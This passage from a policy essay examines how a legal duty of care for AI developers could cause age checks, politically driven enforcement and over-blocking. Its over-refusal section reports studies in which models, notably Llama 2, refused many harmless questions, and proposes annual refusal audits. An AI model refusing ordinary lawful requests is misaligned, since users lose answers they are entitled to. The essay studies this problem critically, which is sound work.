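Identity checks mostly follow from duties toward minors, because a company cannot treat children differently without knowing which users are children. Both versions of KOSA state that they do not require age verification, but the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies might verify ages anyway to be sure of complying, while others might change their services for everyone. If companies verify ages, adults would have to hand over identity documents or face scans to use a lawful service, and EFF notes that hackers have already breached several age-verification providers. FIRE's legislative counsel, Coleman (2026), objects that a package backed by Florida's governor would effectively make everyone identify themselves before using an AI system.

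The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The decision gives less support to age checks on a general-purpose chatbot, because minors have a right to most of what the chatbot produces. A duty that protected users of every age equally would give developers less reason to check ages. A duty limited to preventing catastrophes would hardly require age checks, though it might lead developers to check the identity of people who want access to the most dangerous capabilities. Those identity checks would affect far fewer people, and the case for them is much stronger.

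### Political use of a vague duty

An official who dislikes certain ideas can use a vague duty against the companies that distribute them. After the Senate committee approved KOSA, Senator Edward Markey worried in a statement from his office (2026) that officials could turn the bill against LGBTQ+ young people. He also accused the Federal Trade Commission under President Trump of already targeting transgender children. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) predicted "a censorship and surveillance nightmare" if the commission enforced the duty.

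The danger exists whichever party is in power. One state's attorney general might claim that a chatbot harms teenagers by discussing gender transition, and another's might claim that it harms them by discouraging transition. An official may not need to win in court, since the company could change its model to avoid the cost of an investigation. Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* describes this kind of pressure, in which governments regulate speakers through the private companies that carry their speech.

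Giving enforcement to a more independent body would reduce the risk, but a precise list of harms would reduce it more. An official can stretch "psychological harm" to fit a political complaint much more easily than "expert-level help in creating a chemical weapon". The list would also protect a company that fights a case in court, because a judge could dismiss a case that plainly falls outside it.

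### Evidence on over-blocking

Nobody has measured the effect of a general duty of care on frontier developers, because no American statute imposes one. The closest evidence comes from other rules that hold companies liable for the content they carry.

Under copyright law in the United States and Europe, online services can generally avoid liability by removing material after a complaint. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and sent them false complaints. Seven of the providers removed the text. A 2016 study of American copyright complaints by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity, though this is a count of complaints, not of wrongful removals.

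FOSTA, a 2018 law, exposed websites to greater liability for promoting prostitution and sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal-advertisements section before the law took effect, although most of the advertisements were lawful. Three years later, federal auditors found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once. FOSTA is the most worrying precedent because Craigslist reacted to the threat of liability without waiting to see how officials would use the law.

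In *Internet Platforms*, the lawyer Daphne Keller argues that private companies cannot be expected to draw lines that legislators and courts have left unclear. Her argument applies with some force to a statute that requires "reasonable care" without specifying what that means.

A duty of care for AI would probably lead to less over-blocking than these rules. A copyright complaint names one item, and a company can nearly guarantee that it avoids liability by removing it, whereas a duty of care does not penalize a company for each bad answer. Craigslist could close a small part of its business and keep the rest, but answering questions is a chatbot's main purpose. In the painkiller example, if each unnecessary refusal cost the developer 17 cents in lost business, the developer would keep the moderate filter even under strict liability.

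Over-blocking is worse with AI models than in content moderation. A moderator who wrongly removes a post affects only that post, but a developer that makes its model more cautious changes the answers for every user at once, and few of those users will know that the model could have answered.

Developers also over-block without any statute. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models on harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright, while GPT-4 refused fewer than a tenth. Meta and OpenAI were subject to the same American law, so the difference came from how they trained their models. The figures are weak evidence about current models because those tested are now old, but the method is still useful. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research project at Vanderbilt University,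 published a chapter on measuring free expression in AI tools.

A legislature could have an independent body ask the leading models a fixed set of lawful questions before a duty of care takes effect and every year afterwards. Refusals would have to be counted separately for medicine, chemistry, suicide and politics, because a model could become far more cautious about one of them without much change in its overall refusal rate. If refusals rose sharply, the legislature could narrow the list of harms or explicitly protect particular kinds of answer.
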